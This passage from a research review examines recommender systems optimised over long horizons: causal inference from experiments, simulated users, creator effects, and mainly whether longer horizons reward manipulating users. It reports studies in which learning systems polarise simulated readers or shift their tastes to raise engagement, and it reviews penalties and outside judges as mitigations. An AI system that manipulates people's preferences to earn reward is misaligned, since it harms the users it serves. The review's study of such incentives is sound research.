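Van Goffrier and colleagues recovered the right answer in simulated linear data, except near that point. Their more realistic test used the ages and blood pressures of 19,345 stroke patients, with age as the hidden cause, but they generated the early results and late outcomes from their own equations. The method had only 20% to 40% less bias than a version that did not correct for the hidden cause's effect on the early result, even though most of the equations were true by construction.

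Other designs use richer measurements instead of assuming linear relationships. *Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination* (2022) uses several early outcomes to correct for a hidden cause that acts throughout. Kawato (2026), in *What Should an Experiment Measure?*, considers records that contain only a crude measure of the hidden cause. Nadia's app might have years of one-tap mood ratings with three possible answers, along with questionnaires from day 60. A short experiment would collect the same ratings alongside a detailed mood assessment to show how the two are related under each ranking. The analyst can then work out from the records how mood affected both exposure and later wellbeing.

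The assessment must be detailed enough that the one-tap rating adds no information about what people saw or how they later felt. But it can't distinguish more than three levels of mood, because the ratings have only three answers. Adding detail therefore helps meet the first requirement but makes the second harder to meet. When Kawato tried the method on data from Job Corps, an American training programme, the data didn't meet the first requirement, because people in the same earnings category went on to earn different amounts depending on how many weeks they had worked. Without that requirement, the method gives only a range for the effect, and the range included both gains and losses. It excluded losses only under the added assumption that people in a higher earnings category one year earn at least as much on average the next year as people in a lower one.

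All of these methods need records of the late outcome, so a service that has never asked its users about their wellbeing has no outcome data to combine with its experiments.

### Simulated users

An accurate simulator would avoid most of these problems, because engineers could simulate 60 days in minutes and repeat them with one decision changed. Early simulators relied on their designers' assumptions. In Google's RecSim platform, the designer specifies probability distributions for users and items and a rule for how users choose. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises RecSim's models as too simple and notes that such distributions are hard to get right without enough data. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) makes the same criticism of RecSim, its successor RecSim NG and several similar toolkits.

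Simulated users whose behaviour is assumed can still be good enough for a narrow question. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach studied whether corrections for popularity bias last as a system retrains on its own results. Their simulated users pick one of 30 recommended items uniformly at random and give it a rating of around 4, with a standard deviation of 0.3. This is reasonable for studying which items a system promotes, but no recommendation can make these users better or worse off because they like everything about equally.

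KuaiSim instead learns from data, using the KuaiRand logs. It has separate parts for a user's immediate reactions, for leaving a session and, as *AURO* (2023) describes, for the probability of returning on each following day. *KuaiSim* lists poor consistency with real data among the weaknesses of earlier simulators, but its own simulator still has some of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) found that clicks varied little from one simulated user to another, although likes depended more on preferences. The paper also changed the rule for leaving so that session length would depend on how users reacted to the recommendations.

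A simulator fitted to logs can inherit their confounding. If it were fitted to the data on soothing videos in the table, its simulated users would become less happy after watching them. A learner with unlimited simulated experience could also exploit any unrealistic rule in the simulator.

Newer simulators give a language model a user profile and ask it to act as that user. According to *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), most profiles come from real interaction data, and designers add a memory of earlier events. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026), simulated users browse pages of films, games or books, reading a title and short description for each item and a longer description if they click. Their behaviour often looks lifelike, but *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems* (2026) warns that this can be misleading. For example, designers typically give a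 simulated user one trait that sets how long it browses and others that set what it likes. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that the first trait also changed what the users liked, and that this distorted their satisfaction scores. A study of long-term value would be especially vulnerable to this problem, because it aims to separate how much people use a service from how much they benefit.

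Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, checked simulated users against 67 past tests of marketing banners at a large online retailer. For each test, they gave a general-purpose language model the profile of each of 1,000 customers who had been in it and asked whether that customer would click on each banner. The simulation predicted the right direction in 70% of tests. Always guessing that the new banner wins would have been right in 57%, and the real tests were so noisy that repeating one would reproduce its direction only 69% of the time. Hut and Masoero conclude that there is no clear evidence the simulation could tell good banners from bad. It also tended to predict gains, which helped its score because most of the real effects were positive. The simulated launch decision matched the real one in 41% of tests, against 33% for random guessing.

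The simulated effects were also several times too large. To correct this, the researchers had the model predict how the same customers had behaved before the test, which was already known, and rescaled its output to match. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 77 on 16 of the tests. But most real effects in the benchmark were small, so predicting no effect might also have scored well.

Their analysis assumes that a profile contains everything that affects a person's response. They think this is probably false, and that profiles are likely to omit mood and current intentions, among other things. These hidden causes also confound the logs, and they matter far more for wellbeing on day 60 than for a click on a banner.

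These checks measure clicks, ratings, satisfaction with a session, or return visits, and none compares simulated with real wellbeing weeks later. A team could run such a comparison with existing trials, but it would have to choose them carefully. All five rankings tested by Stray and colleagues had estimated effects on wellbeing close to zero, so a simulator that always predicted no change would pass. The toxicity filter is a better test because it apparently made people feel worse, which few would have guessed. The language model would need to have finished training before the results came out, or it might reproduce them from its training data.

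### Creators and other viewers

Even a perfect model of Nadia would miss part of what a ranking decision does, because the people who make the videos also respond to it. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (Lada, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains how Facebook's feed ranking takes this into account. Its example has two viewers, two creators and two periods, and each viewer sees one post per period. The first creator's post is better, but this creator will not post in the second period whatever happens. The second creator will post again if at least one viewer engages.

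Suppose the first creator's post is worth 0.9 to either viewer, the second's posts are worth 0.4, and value in the second period counts for 90% as much. Showing both viewers the better post gives a total of 1.8, with nothing left to show in the second period. If the feed shows Nadia the second creator's post instead, she gets 0.4 now and 0.36 later. Her total is 0.76, less than the 0.9 she would get from the better post. The other viewer gets 0.9 now and 0.36 later, so the total for both rises to 2.02. A Q-function that counts only Nadia's own rewards gives this decision a negative advantage, although it is the best one for the two viewers together.

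To find out which creators post more when they reach more people, Facebook showed the posts of a random 2% of creators to more of their followers. Compared with a control group of another random 2%, these creators received 26% more likes and 9% more comments, but posted only 0.19% more on average. The response varied between creators. The researchers trained one model to predict how much boosted creators would post and another to predict the same for the control group, then trained a third to predict the difference between the two predictions for each creator. When they split creators by the third model's most important feature, posting rose by 1.5% (± 1.1) in the more responsive group and by 0.11% (± 0.17) in the other. Facebook uses the resulting scores in its ranking. The published results cover how much creators post, but don't show whether viewers were better off. Changes in what creators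 post could matter more for wellbeing than changes in how much they post, for example if creators become more hostile because hostile posts get replies.

Ordinary A/B tests miss these effects because both groups of users see posts from the same creators. Suppose a new ranking raises wellbeing by 0.02 SD directly, and by another 0.04 SD once creators adapt to it. In a test on half of all users, creators might adapt half as much, which adds 0.02 SD to both groups. The treated group then gains 0.04 SD and the control group 0.02 SD, so the measured difference is 0.02 SD, while a full launch would raise wellbeing by 0.06 SD. In a trial with a few thousand participants, creators wouldn't notice the change. The toxicity filter trial has this limitation too. If everyone used the filter, people whose posts it hid would get fewer replies and might post less, or more politely, and the effect on loneliness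 could be quite different.

Randomising creators, as Facebook did, shows how creators respond, but each viewer sees a mixture of boosted and ordinary creators. Measuring the effect on viewers requires changing the ranking for whole communities that have little contact with each other, such as separate language groups. This requires an even larger sample, because people in the same community share weather, news and holidays. If 1% of the variance in wellbeing lies between communities and 1,000 people answer in each, the number of questionnaires needed grows by a factor of 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. Detecting an effect of 0.06 SD would then take about 96,000 completed questionnaires from 96 communities, instead of 8,700.

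## Theory and simulation: whether a longer horizon rewards changing the user

Like creators, users respond to a ranking, and what they see changes their tastes and the standards they judge it by. A recommender rewarded for later outcomes can therefore get more reward either by serving users better or by changing them so that they are easier to satisfy. A recommender rewarded only for the next click gets no reward for planning such a change, because the benefit comes after that click.

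### Two evenings

Suppose Nadia's app recommends one video an evening for two evenings, and its reward is the number of minutes she watches. On the first evening, she would watch a running video for 10 minutes or a celebrity gossip clip for 6. The running video doesn't change her tastes, and she watches for another 10 minutes the next evening. The gossip clip gives her a taste for gossip, and she watches 18 minutes of it the next evening.

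If only the first evening counts, the running video scores higher, at 10 minutes to 6. If both evenings count equally, the gossip clip scores higher, at 24 minutes to 20. With a discount factor γ on the second evening, the clip scores higher when 6 + 18γ > 10 + 10γ, or γ > 0.5. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) gives a similar example from music, in which an agent learns that one band's fans listen the most and starts recommending that band to people who prefer another.

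The problem remains when ratings are the reward. Suppose the reward is Nadia's rating of the second video, and she compares it with the one she saw the night before, so that her rating is 5 plus the second video's quality minus the first's. Two videos of quality 8 earn a 5. A video of quality 4 followed by one of quality 8 earns a 9, so the system gets a higher reward by showing her a worse video on the first evening.

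A longer horizon can increase or reduce a recommender's incentive to influence the user. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a user called Bob who could become a conspiracy theorist. Bob now values being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but once converted he would value each further showing at +100. The total reward from influencing him is therefore −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three. For a simplified class of problems, in which the user has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the first, they prove that every optimal policy changes the user if the horizon is long enough and the average reward is higher after the change. But clickbait attracts clicks immediately and reduces trust later, so a one-step system uses it and a system with a longer horizon may not. Avoiding clickbait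 was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

### Learning to polarise simulated readers

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) uses "user tampering" to mean manipulating people's opinions to raise later engagement. A system can learn to tamper if it can change opinions and doing so would raise its reward. The paper defines a policy as exploiting tampering if it sometimes recommends something that the same training wouldn't have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect opinions.

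The simulated system makes 30 recommendations to a reader, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for each click. One of the five types of reader, the "strong left", has a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Whenever partisan readers see a post from the other side, they become more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance. This rule simplifies findings that exposure to opposing views can polarise people.

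Suppose each opposing post multiplies that chance by 1.2. Showing the strong-left reader only left-wing posts earns 12 clicks on average. Showing four right-wing posts first raises the chance to the limit and earns 0.4 + 26 × 0.75 = 19.9 clicks.

A Q-learning system with a discount factor of 0.999 learned a strategy of this kind. Kasirzadeh and Evans ran its policy 10,000 times with each type of reader. For left-wing readers, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning their preferences and the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing posts. It then showed them left-wing posts, which they had become more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing readers, and used the same strategy on types of partisan reader it hadn't been trained on. With centrists, whose opinions it couldn't change, it recommended what they already liked.

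A simpler policy recommended posts at random for the first ten and then stayed with the most successful source. It earned about as much reward, which Kasirzadeh and Evans take as evidence that the system could have done well without tampering. However, about three of ten random posts come from the opposing side, and with a multiplier of 1.2 per post, three raise a 40% chance to 69%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a policy could earn as much without changing opinions.

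The simulation includes an incentive to polarise by design. The result shows that a standard algorithm can find such an incentive when it is large and the simulated environment is simple, but it does not show whether real feeds contain one.

### Short-sighted learners and long-sighted selection

Setting a short horizon doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested agents that repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with their future selves. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 points and raises the next step's reward by 1 point. With γ = 0 an agent should never cooperate, and agents trained with REINFORCE alone almost never did. Krueger et al. then added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst agents in a group with copies of the best. Many agents now cooperated, although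 each still learned only from its immediate reward, because the outer loop tended to copy agents that had benefited from their own earlier cooperation.

Q-learning with γ = 0 sometimes failed even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time because it assigned credit incorrectly. It tended to repeat its actions, so it usually cooperated right after cooperating, and it credited the current action with the reward produced by the previous one.

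Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender that predicts which article a reader will click on. By design, showing readers a topic increases their interest in it, and readers who like what they see visit more often. In 20 trials, adding the outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner but also caused larger changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. When recommenders were compared at equal accuracy, the extra change appeared only above 60% accuracy, so only fairly accurate recommenders exploited the incentive.

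A company may run a similar outer loop without intending to. If it trains rankers on clicks but keeps whichever version retains the most users in a two-month test, it may select versions that happen to build habits in users, even though no ranker optimizes for later outcomes.

### Estimating a shift and penalising it

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes predicting how a policy will change people's tastes before anyone deploys it. In the paper's simulation, a taste is a direction on a circle, and users' tastes start near 130°. Users gradually adopt tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy. They choose more predictably when their tastes are around 80° or 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting their tastes toward those directions.

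The researchers scored the items users chose in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations, as a stand-in for natural change. Ordinary versions of the recommender optimised only the first score, and penalised versions optimised all three with equal weight.

| Recommender | Current tastes (engagement) | Initial tastes | "Natural" tastes | Sum |
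| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The longer horizon raised engagement by 31%, but users' final choices had no value to them when judged by their initial tastes. The penalty reversed this but removed all the extra engagement. Because the penalised systems were trained on the sum, their high totals show that the optimisation worked but don't show that anyone was better off. The short-sighted recommender moved tastes in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but by less.

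These systems trained on the simulation's true rules, which a real service wouldn't know, so the researchers also trained systems on a model learned from 7,500 recorded sequences of ten choices. Under the true rules, the penalised system still did far better, scoring 15.52 against 3.36. The learned model ranked the policies correctly but badly understated the harm, giving the unpenalised system a score of 7.17, more than twice the true figure. The researchers also chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change users, and assumed that they knew how users' tastes lead to their choices.

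### Which version of the user to follow

The penalty gives weight to Nadia's old tastes, and whether it should is a question of values. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper compares eight answers, and the table shows five of them applied to Bob.

| Whose judgement sets the reward | What the system does with Bob | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him if the horizon exceeds two steps | Rewards making people easier to please |
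| Bob's at the end | Converts him even over one step | Ignores everything he wanted before |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, or keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one | Locks in early views |
| The Bob who would have existed without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on improving his judgement |
| Every possible Bob, each of whom must be at least as well off as without the system | Leaves him alone | Often allows no action at all |

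Following a person's initial wishes can also change that person for the worse. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that follows his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one.

Nadia's case can have the same mathematical structure as Bob's. At first she would rather not see running videos, but two months later she is glad the app kept showing them. Most people would probably approve of the app's influence on her but object to its influence on him. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure alone may not be enough to find the right answer.

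Another of their eight options is to choose one standard, such as wellbeing, and apply it throughout. A taste for gossip or running then counts only for its effect on Nadia's life. The designers still have to defend their choice of standard, and the feed has already influenced the person who answers the questionnaire on day 60.

### Narrower tastes without a plan

Short-sighted ranking can change people too. Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* describes a model, published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026, in which people like a style of music more after some exposure and less after too much. A curator that accounts for this but plans only a short way ahead drops unfamiliar styles before listeners learn to enjoy them. A second curator treats engagement as a fixed sign of quality, so it attributes the effects of its own recommendations to the music.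 Its predictions can be almost perfect while its listeners are bored, because those predictions hold as long as it keeps recommending the same things.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* that the second curator eventually stops exploring. Knight also ran 1,000 simulated trials, in which moderate errors in the recommendations improved listeners' long-run enjoyment by giving overplayed favourites a rest and unfamiliar styles a chance, although too much randomness made things worse. The model uses no data from real listeners. If it is right, shortening the horizon is the wrong remedy. Knight recommends longer evaluation periods and more exploration.

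Live experiments don't settle the matter. Holtz and colleagues found that Spotify users who were given personalised podcast recommendations had less varied listening. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix users, in which better recommendations moved plays from a few huge hits to a larger number of moderately popular titles. Both studies measured what people played, which depends on what the service offers as well as on taste.

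### Whether noise protects users

The simulated agents could learn to manipulate because a single post changed a reader's behaviour substantially and they could train on as many readers as they needed. A real recommendation probably has a tiny effect on later behaviour. If a system can't identify which of 3,000 decisions helped Nadia, it will also have trouble identifying which ones made her easier to please, which is a serious obstacle to elaborate manipulation of individuals.

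This obstacle is smaller when the reward is engagement, which services log for everyone, than when it is wellbeing. It also matters less when a service compares whole policies rather than individual videos. By the formula for A/B tests, a test on about 314,000 users would detect a change in tastes that raised return visits by 0.01 SD. Kuaishou's retention system, for example, could come to favour ranking weights that build compulsive habits without identifying any of the videos responsible. Better credit assignment would further weaken the protection this obstacle gives users, whatever the reward.

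### Limits, baselines and outside judges

A short horizon removes the incentive to change users slowly for later reward, though selection between models can restore it. It doesn't prevent clickbait or unplanned narrowing, and it stops the recommender from learning from outcomes weeks away. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between separate groups of users, so that no learner could benefit from having changed its own group. This worked in their simplest tests but not in the news recommender.

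Another approach is to limit how far tastes may move. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a cap on the shift at each step and a budget for the total shift, both measured against a baseline policy. Choosing a baseline is difficult, because today's feed already influences people and a random feed doesn't represent life without the app. A limit on distance alone also doesn't distinguish a new love of running from a new belief in conspiracy theories.

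Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the incentive to change the user's preferences instead of limiting how much they change. Their method scores each action as though those preferences had followed a baseline, so changing them earns no reward. In 100 runs of a version of Krueger and colleagues' news recommender, this slowed the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained because, in that simulation, even random recommendations increase interest in whatever they show. The method is safe only if such side effects are harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues admit is hard to prove. Beyond a single step, experiments can't isolate the effects the method needs, so it relies on a simulator or further assumptions.

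Applied to wellbeing, the method could also remove real benefits. If the running course helps Nadia by making her enjoy running, a score that assumes her tastes stayed the same leaves out that benefit. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that freezing a model of a user's preferences has a similar drawback, because the model goes out of date when the user changes for their own reasons.

The policy is less able to influence judges whose feeds it doesn't control, such as an independent panel. They know less about Nadia's life than she does, but changes to her feed won't shift their standards. Their independence weakens if the company keeps whichever of many versions of the policy they like best, because their approval then becomes the reward in an outer loop. An occasional veto weakens their independence much less.

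### What deployed systems have shown

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The live tests of long-horizon ranking at YouTube, Kuaishou and Spotify don't measure it either, because their gains could come from better service, changed tastes, or both.

Logs alone can't easily separate these explanations, because the system's estimates of a user's interests can change as well as the interests themselves. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) analyses a field experiment in which a temporary campaign showed people more of one category. Their responses revealed interests the system had underestimated, which can change the feed after the campaign ends even if the users' tastes haven't changed.

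A service could separate the two by randomly giving users short- or long-horizon ranking for 60 days, then showing everyone the same unpersonalised selection for a week. Any difference in what the two groups chose that week would come from the users. If everyone had also written down on day 1 what they wanted from the app, the service could check whether the longer horizon had moved people towards or away from those wishes.
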